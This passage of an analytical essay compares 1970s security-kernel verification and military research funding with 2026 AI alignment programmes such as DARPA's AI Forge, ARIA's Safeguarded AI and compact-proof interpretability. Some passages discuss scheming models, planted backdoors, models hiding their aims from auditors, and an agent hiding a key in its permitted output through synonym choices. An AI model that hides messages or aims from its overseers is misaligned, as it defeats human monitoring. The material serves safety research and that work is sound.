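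DARPA has a reason to hurry. Marge notes that companies now release new models much more often than once a year, so a five-year study of one model would end long after its users had moved on. Kernels change more slowly, which is part of why a long proof could be worthwhile. Short projects suit research on particular models, and they could also let an established laboratory try an idea at a scale it could not otherwise afford. But they are a poor way to develop general methods that would outlast any one model. Boyer and Moore's prover, perhaps the nearest equivalent to such methods, improved for more than twenty years with support from several sponsors before it helped to verify AMD's chips.

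### How closely the reasons match

DARPA hopes AI Forge will speed up the adoption of AI, an aim compatible with seeking assurance. In 1970, the Air Force also wanted assurance so that it could use a new technology. Its Military Airlift Command wanted a shared computer and had no interest in proofs for their own sake.

A clearer difference is that commands in the 1970s mostly kept their secrets apart until secure computers arrived, while the Defense Department is adopting AI when research on assurance is only beginning. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office. Those the office examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The department's January 2026 strategy gives priority to speed, and even its policy on responsible AI has faster adoption as a stated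 goal.

Parts of AI Forge reflect the same priority. In the June challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, DARPA says that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". It has already settled the question of whether to use the technology, and researchers are to make it safe enough to use. NSF quotes one of its officials, Erwin Gianchandani, as expecting the programme to "propel advancements in AI capabilities". The Anderson panel, by contrast, told the Air Force that existing machines were unsafe for multilevel computing.

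*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which predates AI Forge, makes the broader criticism that AI developers have replaced traditional safety methods and terms with vague alternatives, and that these speed up military use by lowering the standard of evidence. AI Forge avoids some of this, since DARPA refers to assurance cases, certification officials and repeatable tests, which are established ideas in safety engineering. But its challenges set no maximum failure rate and no minimum standard of evidence for deployment, whereas class A1 specified exactly what manufacturers had to prove.

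Such a standard may come from elsewhere. The AI Action Plan also called for an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance, and Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) finds the same priority in section 1533 of the annual defence act, which covers methods for testing and assessing AI models. Apollo Research works on such testing and had recommended action on it, so it has an interest in the result. If agencies wrote the standard into their contracts, that would be more convincing evidence than a research agenda that missions require assurance.

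Premise 4 is largely right about what DARPA says it wants. The match with the 1970s is close for sandboxes, poisoned data and mission assurance. It is looser for steerability, which companies need as much as armies do, and weakest for checking AI's scientific results. It is still unknown what the agencies will fund, because DARPA has not yet announced which challenges the first winning teams will work on.

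## Whether alignment offers anything comparable to prove

Premise 5 is that alignment and interpretability resemble formal methods in the respects that mattered. The technical part of the premise depends on whether a large AI model offers anything that researchers could specify and prove, as a kernel did. Five features of a kernel seem to have mattered most. The table compares what kernel researchers had when the Anderson panel reported in 1972 with what alignment researchers have now.

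| Feature | Security kernels in 1972 | Large AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed specification | rules for secret documents, but no definition of a secure computer | none for "does what people intend", some for narrow rules |
| Small critical part | an idea, not yet built | none known |
| Structure designed by people | yes | the architecture, but not the learned weights |
| Stability between versions | most edits are local, but can still break a proof | training can change every weight |
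| Clear test of success | the prospect of proofs that a machine could check | tests that a model may recognise |

### A kernel and a large model

The kernel researchers started with a ranking of documents and people by secrecy, which the armed forces already used and everyone involved accepted. Nobody had written a definition of a secure computer, though, and the Bell–LaPadula rules turned out to miss leaks such as the file lock. Alignment researchers have no comparable set of rules for human intentions, and interpretability does not supply one. An analyst could learn exactly why a model refused an order and still have no agreed rule for whether it should have refused. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that interpretability helps researchers check and control behaviour, while other methods, such as training on human ratings, specify which behaviour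 people want.

The kernel, the small part of an operating system on which its security depends, had to be invented. GCOS III had more than 200,000 instructions, and nobody could have found a kernel by searching through them. Today's AI models also lack such a part, but researchers may yet invent one. However, a kernel can be small because the hardware forces every request through it. Information in a neural network passes through very many units in parallel, and nobody knows how to force every dangerous decision through a few of them.

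People write a kernel's code, so somebody can explain what each subroutine is for. People choose a neural network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. Researchers have to work out the resulting design afterwards.

Changing products were a problem for formal methods too, since Orange Book ratings often arrived after the manufacturer had replaced the product. But editing one subroutine usually leaves the others unchanged, whereas further training can alter a whole model at once. DARPA proposes "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of successive versions but can reveal changes only in the situations tested.

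Formal methods also lacked a clear test of success at first. The parties to the Autodin II contract went to court over what a formal specification was, and SCOMP's engineers later did much of their proof by hand. But by 1973 Boyer and Moore's prover could verify a simple sorting program, so researchers could see what a mechanical check would look like. Interpretability has no generally accepted check for a finished explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* leaves open how confident researchers can be in one explanation when several fit the same behaviour.

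### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that proof can reach AI despite these differences. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system, partly because somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger. They propose three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
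- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it will not.

The main extra requirement, compared with a kernel proof, is a world model. Unlike a rule about a program's outputs, a rule that nobody gets hurt can't be proved without one, because the command "turn left" is safe on one road and fatal on another.

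Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give. For world models, level 0 is having no model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a causal model that experts have fully audited. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A specification at the top level captures mathematically everything people might want in any context. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

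These scales make the proposal less all-or-nothing than its title suggests. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, without having to define harm in general.

The paper compares AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is a good argument for understanding but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on tests and generous safety margins.

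### Modelling the world and specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the main objections themselves. One is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

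If ε is one in 1,000, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and the evidence that ε is that low has to come from observation.

They also argue, less convincingly, that accurate world models must be possible if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans. A plan needs a model that is accurate along one route to its goal, but a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The system's knowledge might also be in weights nobody can read. A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. seL4's developers defend their list of assumptions in the same way, although their list is short because a kernel interacts so little with the outside world.

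People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian one metre from the road could step out at 2 metres per second. A car that must be able to stop before the pedestrian reaches the road has half a second to do so. If it brakes at 8 metres per second every second, it can approach at no more than 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres an hour. The proof would be sound, but the car would have to drive that slowly past every bus stop. Its designers could let it go faster by assuming that pedestrians look before they step out, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

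The other objection is that nobody can specify harm. The word has disputed edge cases, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person receiving it. Designers can use a measurable substitute, but one that matches people's judgements in normal situations may stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). Learning the specification from people's behaviour is also unreliable, because most data fit more than one set of preferences.

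In reply, Dalrymple and colleagues note that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal goal, and that AI could help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts conflict. They also recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are too hard to specify. For example, a car's designers can define a collision even though they cannot define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. This approach is practical for physical harm but helps much less with bad advice.

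### Safeguarded AI changes direction

David Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice at ARIA, which has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim of developing a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in uses such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

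In 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to soon acquire many of the same abilities. He favoured a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a first demonstration, and cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be made secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

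Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, sets out its plan as of May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

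The programme began as an attempt to prove that AI systems would act safely in the world, but it now mostly uses AI to prove properties of other software. This change makes it weaker support for premise 5. The newer work is a natural continuation of formal methods, but it does not directly make an AI model pursue what people intend.

Some of the research still concerns neural networks that control machinery. Ammann hopes to verify them with certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a network controls a heater, and x is the difference in degrees between a room's temperature and its target, at most 10 at the start. A checker confirms that, for every x in this range, x² falls by at least a tenth each minute. After n minutes x² is then at most 100 × 0.9ⁿ, so the room is within one degree of its target after 44 minutes. Nobody has to understand how the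 network chooses its settings. But the proof requires a number that measures success and a reliable equation for how the room warms up, and a general-purpose assistant has no equivalent of either.

Dalrymple has since left the director's post. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he argues that global coordination around safe uses of AI is no longer plausible, and that much now depends on whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared ideas of good and form defensive coalitions. He still considers verified software essential but no longer expects proof to be enough, which matters because he is one of its leading advocates. He seems to have moved away from the old agenda more for political than mathematical reasons.

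### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) directly connected interpretability and formal proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove how well it performs with less work than testing it on every input. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

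There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Having a computer try them all gives a perfect but very long proof. To find shorter ones, the researchers first worked out what the networks do. A network divides its attention among the four numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much as it would give a number smaller by 1. It then copies each number in proportion to the attention that number gets. Given 50, 20, 10 and 49, it puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 50 and nearly all the rest on 49, so it answers 50.

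One proof uses only the general layout of the network. It shows that if such a network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on mixtures of them. To cover the input 50, 20, 10, 49, it is enough to check inputs made from 50, 20 and 49 and inputs made from 50, 10 and 49, all ending in 49. The number of cases is then proportional to 64 cubed instead of 64 to the fourth power. Still shorter proofs also use the attention pattern. The table shows averages over all 151 networks.

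| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, or 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the attention pattern too | 2²¹, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for reducing errors in sums | 2²¹, or 2 million | 34.9% |

These figures are minimums. The networks in the third row are right 99.92 per cent of the time, but the short proof guarantees only 70.2 per cent. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the network. Among proofs of similar length, a more faithful explanation gave a higher minimum, so the minimum can be used to grade the explanation behind the proof.

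The approach may also help when models are retrained. The researchers wrote each general argument once, along with a program that calculates the guaranteed accuracy from a particular network's weights. After retraining a network, a developer could rerun the program instead of writing a new proof, as long as the new network still worked in much the same way.

The greatest difficulty is that no explanation matches a network exactly, and a proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 such errors each independently shift a score up or down by 0.1. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 1 (0.1 × √100), but in the worst case it is 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the network will almost never go wrong, but the proof has to allow for failure on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why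 such errors cancel. If they are right, better interpretability alone won't make proofs about large models practical.

### Larger networks and rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to assess earlier researchers' two competing explanations of how small networks combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation, which partly unified the two, gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on rearrangements of five objects.

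The program that calculates the guarantee does not assume that the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation leads to a low guarantee but never to a false one. Milner's LCF similarly prevented a faulty program from creating a false theorem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any source for accuracy and simplicity.

Automatic verifiers offer another route. Researchers usually test a circuit, a part of a network they believe accounts for some behaviour, by switching off everything else and trying a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits in small image-recognition networks, but used a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's for every image within a small range of the originals.

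On four sets of images, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling met this standard. All the circuits found by the new method met it, and they were only slightly larger. But on one set, finding a circuit took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models. The method guarantees only that the circuit imitates the network, including the network's mistakes.

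*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate compact proofs for language models automatically, at least in principle, rather than writing each one by hand. The method converts a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activity in many layers at once as a combination of simpler features, into a proof. The researchers tried it on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, about 4,000 times as large as the networks that pick the biggest number. They obtained informative limits on the error within individual layers of one type, but none for the whole model.

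Part of the problem is that several features act on the same unit at once. The researchers trained the crosscoder to avoid this, which raised the strongest feature's average share of the activity at each unit from 30 to 80 per cent, while the crosscoder's error in reproducing the model's activity grew by only 20 per cent. This is progress on one source of error, but the proof still fails for a model with 33 million weights, which is tiny for a language model.

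### Verified software around an untrusted model

The software around a model is the closest parallel to a security kernel. For its sandbox challenge, DARPA wants designs that are "provably secure-by-construction" even if the agent inside is untrustworthy. If such a sandbox ran on seL4, an agent without a capability for a file could not read it, whatever its weights contained. The proof would not depend on how the agent behaved, just as the partition on the HACMS helicopter did not depend on how the camera software behaved.

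A sandbox can have all five features in the table. Its access rules are easy to state, and the software that enforces them can be small. People design that software, and it can stay the same when a developer replaces the model. A computer can also check proofs about it. Premise 5 therefore holds well for containment.

DARPA warns that checking every action before it takes effect could cause too much delay, and suggests checking only high-stakes actions in advance and auditing the rest later. Somebody then has to decide which actions are high-stakes, and an agent could still do serious harm through a series of steps that each look minor.

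Formal methods can also check what an agent tells people. The Cognitive Revolution describes an Amazon service that translates a written policy, such as a staff handbook, into variables and logical rules, which the customer can test and correct. The service then checks an agent's answers against those rules. If a handbook grants parental leave after 12 months of employment, the service can catch an agent that promises leave to somebody with 11. But if that employee also spent two months as a contractor, somebody has to decide whether those months count. A mistake in translating the handbook would make the check wrong even if its logic was perfect.

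A sandbox can't prevent harm that an agent does with the permissions it has. For example, an agent might read maintenance records and recommend which helicopters to ground. The sandbox can stop it from altering the records or sending them to an enemy, but not from recommending that a faulty helicopter fly. The agent could also hide secrets in its permitted output, as programs did with covert channels. If a report has 128 places where either of two synonyms would fit, the agent's choices can encode a 128-bit encryption key. Removing more permissions would make the agent safer but less useful.

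For some tasks, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to write ordinary software and then verifying that software, so that the finished system doesn't rely on a neural network. This might suit a power grid controller, whose task engineers can describe precisely. It would be much harder for an assistant that has to interpret whatever people ask of it, and alignment matters most for systems of that kind.

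### Standards short of proof

If proofs about large models remain impractical, interpretability needs another standard of success. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has proposed one. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. ARC has since adopted a more specific goal, that an explanation of a network should predict its behaviour at least as well as random sampling does.

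This would be most valuable for rare failures, which are slow to measure with random trials. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 million trials, but a method that works from the network's structure might need none. According to *Low probability estimation*, ARC conjectures that such a method can match or beat sampling for any quantity that sampling can estimate, and this could serve as a formal definition of interpretability.

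However, people might not understand the explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. Such an explanation would be enough to estimate a risk, but it would not help a commander who wants to know why a system chose a target.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports an early success for ARC, whose method beat sampling on wide, simple networks with random weights. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped pay for the work, so at least one government body already funds basic research of this kind. But the networks were untrained, so they had not learned any of the behaviour that alignment researchers want to explain.

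*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another worry, that a good explanation of a model's performance could leave out scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Scheming might not affect performance during training, so an explanation focused on performance would not need to include it. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most such questions.

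Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone make a better decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this test to a small audit. The researchers trained two models, only one of them on toxic comments, and calculated how much an explanation could help an auditor tell which was which. A list of the three most important internal features could help nearly as much as the full explanation. But the auditor had only two possibilities to choose between, both known in advance.

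Harder audits could measure how often auditors find a flaw that is really there, which the HACMS trials did not measure for their attackers. Researchers could plant hidden flaws in 20 models and count how many the auditors find. If the auditors found 16, a clean audit of a new model would be fairly strong evidence that it had no such flaw, provided that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. A model deliberately hiding its aims would probably be harder to catch.

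## What a security sponsor pays for and what it restricts

Premise 5 has both a technical and an institutional side. A sponsor decides which questions to fund, and sometimes who may see the answers. Alignment researchers who take security money may therefore adopt the agencies' habits, including any that held formal methods back. Historians have argued about such effects for decades, mostly in physics.

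### The argument over Cold War physics

Paul Forman criticised military funding of physics in 1987, concluding that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy", as Wang recounts in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*. Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020) cites Forman's figures, which show that the military supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. Stuart Leslie came to a similar view after studying MIT and Stanford. According to Understanding Society's *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), he warned that military priorities all but guaranteed research in directions that a more traditional university would not have chosen.

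Daniel Kevles disagreed in 1990, arguing that military work had made physics more diverse, and that most physicists welcomed this and were content to contribute to national security. Their contentment doesn't refute Forman, since people under an illusion of autonomy would also be content. What physicists worked on is better evidence. Critics had used quantum electronics and quantum optics as prime examples of distortion, but *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) finds that the physicists who built military devices in these fields were also pursuing fundamental questions. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research money went to nonmilitary work.

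Some of the disagreement is about whether to count the number of physicists working on fundamental questions or their share of the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 physicists, 50 of them working on fundamental questions, and that military money raises the total to 400, of whom 100 work on fundamental questions. A critic can point out that the share fell from 50 to 25 per cent, and a defender can reply that the number doubled. Nobody knows what the 400 would have studied with civilian money.

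Military sponsors could also be less intrusive than civilian ones. The Navy's research office paid for Stanford's early electron accelerators, and Robert Hofstadter used one of them for work that won him a Nobel Prize. In 1957 Stanford's physicists asked three agencies to fund a two-mile-long accelerator. Privately they preferred the Navy because it tended to give universities more freedom than the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which had a reputation for micromanagement.

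### The Navy and the oceans

Oceanographers had less choice, because the Office of Naval Research was their only patron in the United States for several decades, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Naomi Oreskes's 2021 book *Science on a Mission*. Harvard University's page for the book summarises her verdict on the Navy's money as "both enabling and constricting".

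Her evidence for the first half is strong. The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water, so it paid for research on the layer where temperature changes quickly with depth. That research contributed to a theory of how the deep ocean circulates, a subject that almost everyone else had ignored. The Navy also wanted the deep-sea vessel Alvin for military work such as salvaging sunken submarines. Oceanographers waited three years to use it for their own research, but they later used it to find hydrothermal vents with communities of life that do not depend on sunlight.

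Watkins and Ohnesorge sort the constraints into six types in *Science on a Mission* (2023), another review. One type was secrecy. Only US citizens could get clearance to see classified data, and researchers could not discuss the data with the wider scientific community, which slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics. Some oceanographers got around the rules by publishing deliberately coarse maps of the sea floor.

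The damage from neglect took longer to appear. The Navy had little use for marine biology and funded little of it. Years later, oceanographers proposed to measure ocean warming by timing pulses of sound, which travel at different speeds in warmer and colder water. When biologists and members of the public asked how the noise would affect marine mammals, the oceanographers had no convincing answer. Oreskes calls such gaps in knowledge "domains of ignorance".

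Deborah Poskanzer, who reviewed the book for Issues in Science and Technology, wanted more on the Navy's own view and on the effects of private sponsors. The effects of private sponsors matter because every sponsor neglects something, and a gap is more likely to last when a field has only one sponsor, as oceanography did and security kernels very nearly did.

Computer security had a similar gap because military secrecy rules shaped the Bell–LaPadula model and protection against tampering came second. The Orange Book reinforced the gap because, as the National Research Council points out, it gave manufacturers no credit for protection beyond its requirements, so a company that did more for integrity would not have earned a better rating.

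### Approved provers and export licences

MacKenzie and Pottinger name three verification tools that the NSA's evaluation centre approved for class A1: Gypsy, HDM and the System Development Corporation's Formal Development Methodology. Restricting developers to approved tools made sense because a proof is worth little if the prover is faulty, and the centre's small staff could not learn a new tool for every product. But a researcher with a better prover could not offer it to A1 developers until the centre approved it.

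Approval also brought the forced move to Multics and the export controls that Stephen Walker complained about. He remembers telling the NSA's management to keep its staff away from the technologies "because they'll kill them". Walker was not a neutral witness, because he had staked his programme on verification and had wanted somebody else to run the centre. Although the provers behind seL4 and CompCert were developed in Britain and France, outside the American system of approval, ACL2 and PVS later flourished in the United States, so the list did no permanent harm to American research.

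The export rules classed some theorem provers as auxiliary military equipment. They also covered any computer system that had earned, or could earn, a B3 or A1 rating, whether or not it contained encryption. Even technical papers about such a system needed a licence. Exporting verification tools also required an informal agreement between the foreign government and the US government to monitor how people installed and used them.

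The National Academies found that companies had applied for about 15 licences a year for highly rated systems over the previous three years, and that the government had granted every one. About half the applications came from American companies that wanted to send technical data to their own subsidiaries.

The perfect approval rate counts only companies that applied, so it doesn't show whether the controls deterred others. Manufacturers could export ordinary computers without delay under a Commerce Department licence. Building B3 security into one of these computers would have moved it into the State Department's process for munitions, and the National Academies' committee thought no manufacturer would consider this for a mainstream product. Large manufacturers often earned half their revenue abroad. If the delays lost them one foreign sale in ten (an invented figure), that would cost them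 5 per cent of revenue, as much as Honeywell's marketing staff thought an A1 rating could add over B3.

Secrecy could also delay publication. Clark Weissman's team at the System Development Corporation kept most of its specifications for Blacker unclassified so that other specialists could look for mistakes. In 1988, Weissman presented a conference paper on Blacker's engineering and what the team had learned, but permission to publish was withdrawn and the paper did not appear until 1992.

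### The NSA's two missions

The government gave two reasons for the controls. Foreign governments with secure computers are harder to spy on, and the more widely a product circulates, the more chances an enemy has to study it for weaknesses.

The first reason comes from a conflict within the NSA, which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. A kernel that protects the Pentagon's data would protect a foreign ministry's equally well. The second reason weakens as proofs improve. George Jelen, an NSA officer, observed in 1985 that secrecy would seem to add nothing to a system that was provably impenetrable. But no system of the time was close to provably impenetrable. An A1 proof covered only the design, so keeping the details secret could still hide undiscovered flaws from attackers.

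Walker wanted the civilian National Bureau of Standards to house the evaluation centre. Under his compromise with the NSA's director, the centre was inside the agency but separate from its code-makers. That separation ended as the NSA merged its work on computers and communications in 1985 and absorbed the centre's research and evaluation in 1990.

The struggle continued outside the agency for a decade. The National Research Council's *The Need to Establish an Information Security Foundation* (1991) describes how a 1984 presidential directive extended the NSA's influence to unclassified information in civilian agencies and, to a limited extent, to private companies. Congress objected and in 1987 gave responsibility for sensitive but unclassified information to the Bureau of Standards, soon renamed NIST.

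NIST got the job without the means to do it. Its security programme received $2.5 million in 1990, while the NSA's budget was around $10 billion, though that also paid for intelligence. NIST also relied on the NSA for technical help and had agreed not to create product ratings that competed with the NSA's. It sponsored none of the basic research on secure operating systems. The council's committee concluded that neither agency could serve ordinary users well, and recommended a private, non-profit foundation with users and manufacturers on its board.

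These restrictions probably hurt formal methods less than the shortage of American customers did, but they made it harder to make up for that shortage by selling abroad.

### What a mission sponsor wants from alignment

An agency that will use an AI system on missions has obvious reasons to fund some parts of alignment research and weaker reasons to fund others. The table compares those reasons with DARPA's research agenda for AI Forge, published in June 2026.

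| Question | Mission sponsor's reason to fund it | Place in the AI Forge agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system do what its operator intends? | strong | steerability, intervention during operation |
| Can people predict how it will behave? | strong | causal interpretability, predictive evaluation |
| Can an enemy tamper with it? | strong | all five challenges on adversarial robustness |
| Which orders should it refuse? | mixed | none |
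| How might it affect outsiders? | mixed | privacy, and harm from rogue AI scientists |
| Whose values should it follow when people disagree? | weak | none |

DARPA's usual standard for good behaviour is "operator intent". Models should adhere to it, sandboxes should contain agents whose goals diverge from it, and automatic controls should correct agents that depart from it. At the end of the report, DARPA hopes for evidence that AI performs in a way "aligned with our national security interests". The report does not discuss ethics, the laws of war or civilians.

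That omission is some evidence of what AI Forge will pay for, but only weak evidence of the Defense Department's attitudes, because DARPA was listing technical problems for universities and the department has a separate policy on responsible AI.

Armed forces that intend to obey the law should want a system that can recognise and refuse an unlawful order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and judges each order correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will refuse about 10 unlawful orders and about 100 lawful ones, so roughly ten out of eleven refusals will be mistakes. If it wrongly refused only one lawful order in 10,000, about ten out of eleven refusals would be right. Research could achieve that improvement, but a commander who has just suffered 100 wrongful refusals could more cheaply buy a system that never refuses.

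Within a military, the chain of command largely settles whose wishes count. A sponsor still has reason to study conflicts inside the chain, since the Air Force would not want an agent to help a rogue officer against the service. The second AI Forge agenda includes a challenge on enforcing authorised bounds, which could cover such conflicts. The agenda is much less likely to cover disagreements between people with no common superior, such as a public chatbot's users and the people they ask it about.

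Effects on outsiders matter to a military when they affect the mission or break the law, as civilian casualties can. Slower and more diffuse effects, such as those on employment or public debate, have little bearing on a mission, just as marine mammals had little bearing on submarine warfare.

### More open research, with limits on who may lead it

AI Forge's rules on publication are very different from those of the 1980s. The table compares the older restrictions with the rules GovSignals publishes for the new programme.

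| Subject | NSA and export rules, 1980s to 1990 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the sponsor | NSA grantees could not | public list of sponsors |
| Sharing results | licences for provers and some technical papers | fundamental research, with permissive open-source licences |
| Nationality | NSA passed technology directly only to firms with US majority ownership | only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects |

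Fundamental research is work whose results researchers ordinarily publish. GovSignals encourages teams to use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including companies and foreign governments, use and change the software. This removes most of the problem Walker complained of. The list of sponsors still has one vague entry, "IC", for the intelligence community, and does not name the NSA.

Some results can be hard to check even when the code is open. In the first cycle, teams use AI companies' models through the cloud. Other researchers can download a team's software afterwards, but they may not have access to the model the team tested it on.

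Most of the remaining restrictions limit who can take part. A researcher on an H-1B work visa may be a project's technical lead but not its principal investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. Only US universities and military academies may apply. The Australian group that built seL4 was a partner in HACMS, but it could not have led an AI Forge project. Because so much of the best work on formal methods came from abroad, this rule may weaken the program.

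### Two disputes in 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and reported them to the US government. The NSA then asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times story that Digg summarised in December. The companies are withholding their methods, but their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause.

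The request had a defensible purpose, since early publication could help criminals exploit the weak algorithms before anyone has replaced them. But the agency that would coordinate the work also breaks codes. Thirty years earlier, the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) described the same conflict between the needs of signals intelligence and those of American businesses trying to protect their information.

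Most alignment research has nothing to do with cryptography. Adversarial robustness is the most likely area for a similar conflict, because a team that learns to defend a model against hidden triggers may also learn to plant them. An agency that wanted to attack a rival's models could prefer to keep such a method secret, whatever the programme's rules on open licences.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic bears more directly on the question of refusal. The company sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A month earlier, a court in California had ruled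 that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government has a serious argument that a supplier able to influence its models after delivery is a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted it. From that point of view, the Pentagon was asking for resistance to tampering. One can also believe that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide how to use lawful weapons. But the dispute suggests that the department regards limits set by outsiders as product defects and would therefore be unlikely to pay for research on building more such limits. The evidence is indirect, because the Pentagon was buying a product and DARPA funds research.

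The institutional half of premise 5 is therefore more accurate about what the sponsor wants to buy than about how it treats the results. AI Forge takes its questions from the sponsor's mission, as the work of the 1970s did, but so far it has avoided most of the secrecy.

### Whether obedience comes first

Defenders of mission funding can reply that if nobody can make a model reliably do what one operator plainly wants, nobody can make it respect the wishes of a whole society or refuse orders it should refuse. Goal misgeneralisation, for example, would undermine a model trained to protect civilians as much as one trained to follow convoys. On this view, DARPA is funding work that everybody needs, and the dispute over values can be settled later.

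Much of this is right. Methods for finding out why a model acted, or for predicting when it will fail, work the same way no matter who chose its goals. Formal methods are an encouraging precedent because the seL4 kernel enforces whatever permissions its owner sets. DARPA put it into a military helicopter, and it also keeps functions separate in a civilian air-traffic voice system.

The reply is weaker if "obedience" means doing whatever the current operator says. To refuse a harmful order, a model must put something above the operator's wishes, and training that always rewards compliance could make that priority harder to add later. The HACMS rule that an aircraft must obey any authorised user was reasonable for a research helicopter with a safety pilot. The same rule would be dangerous for thousands of capable agents if someone stole the credentials or if their rightful holder meant to misuse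 them.

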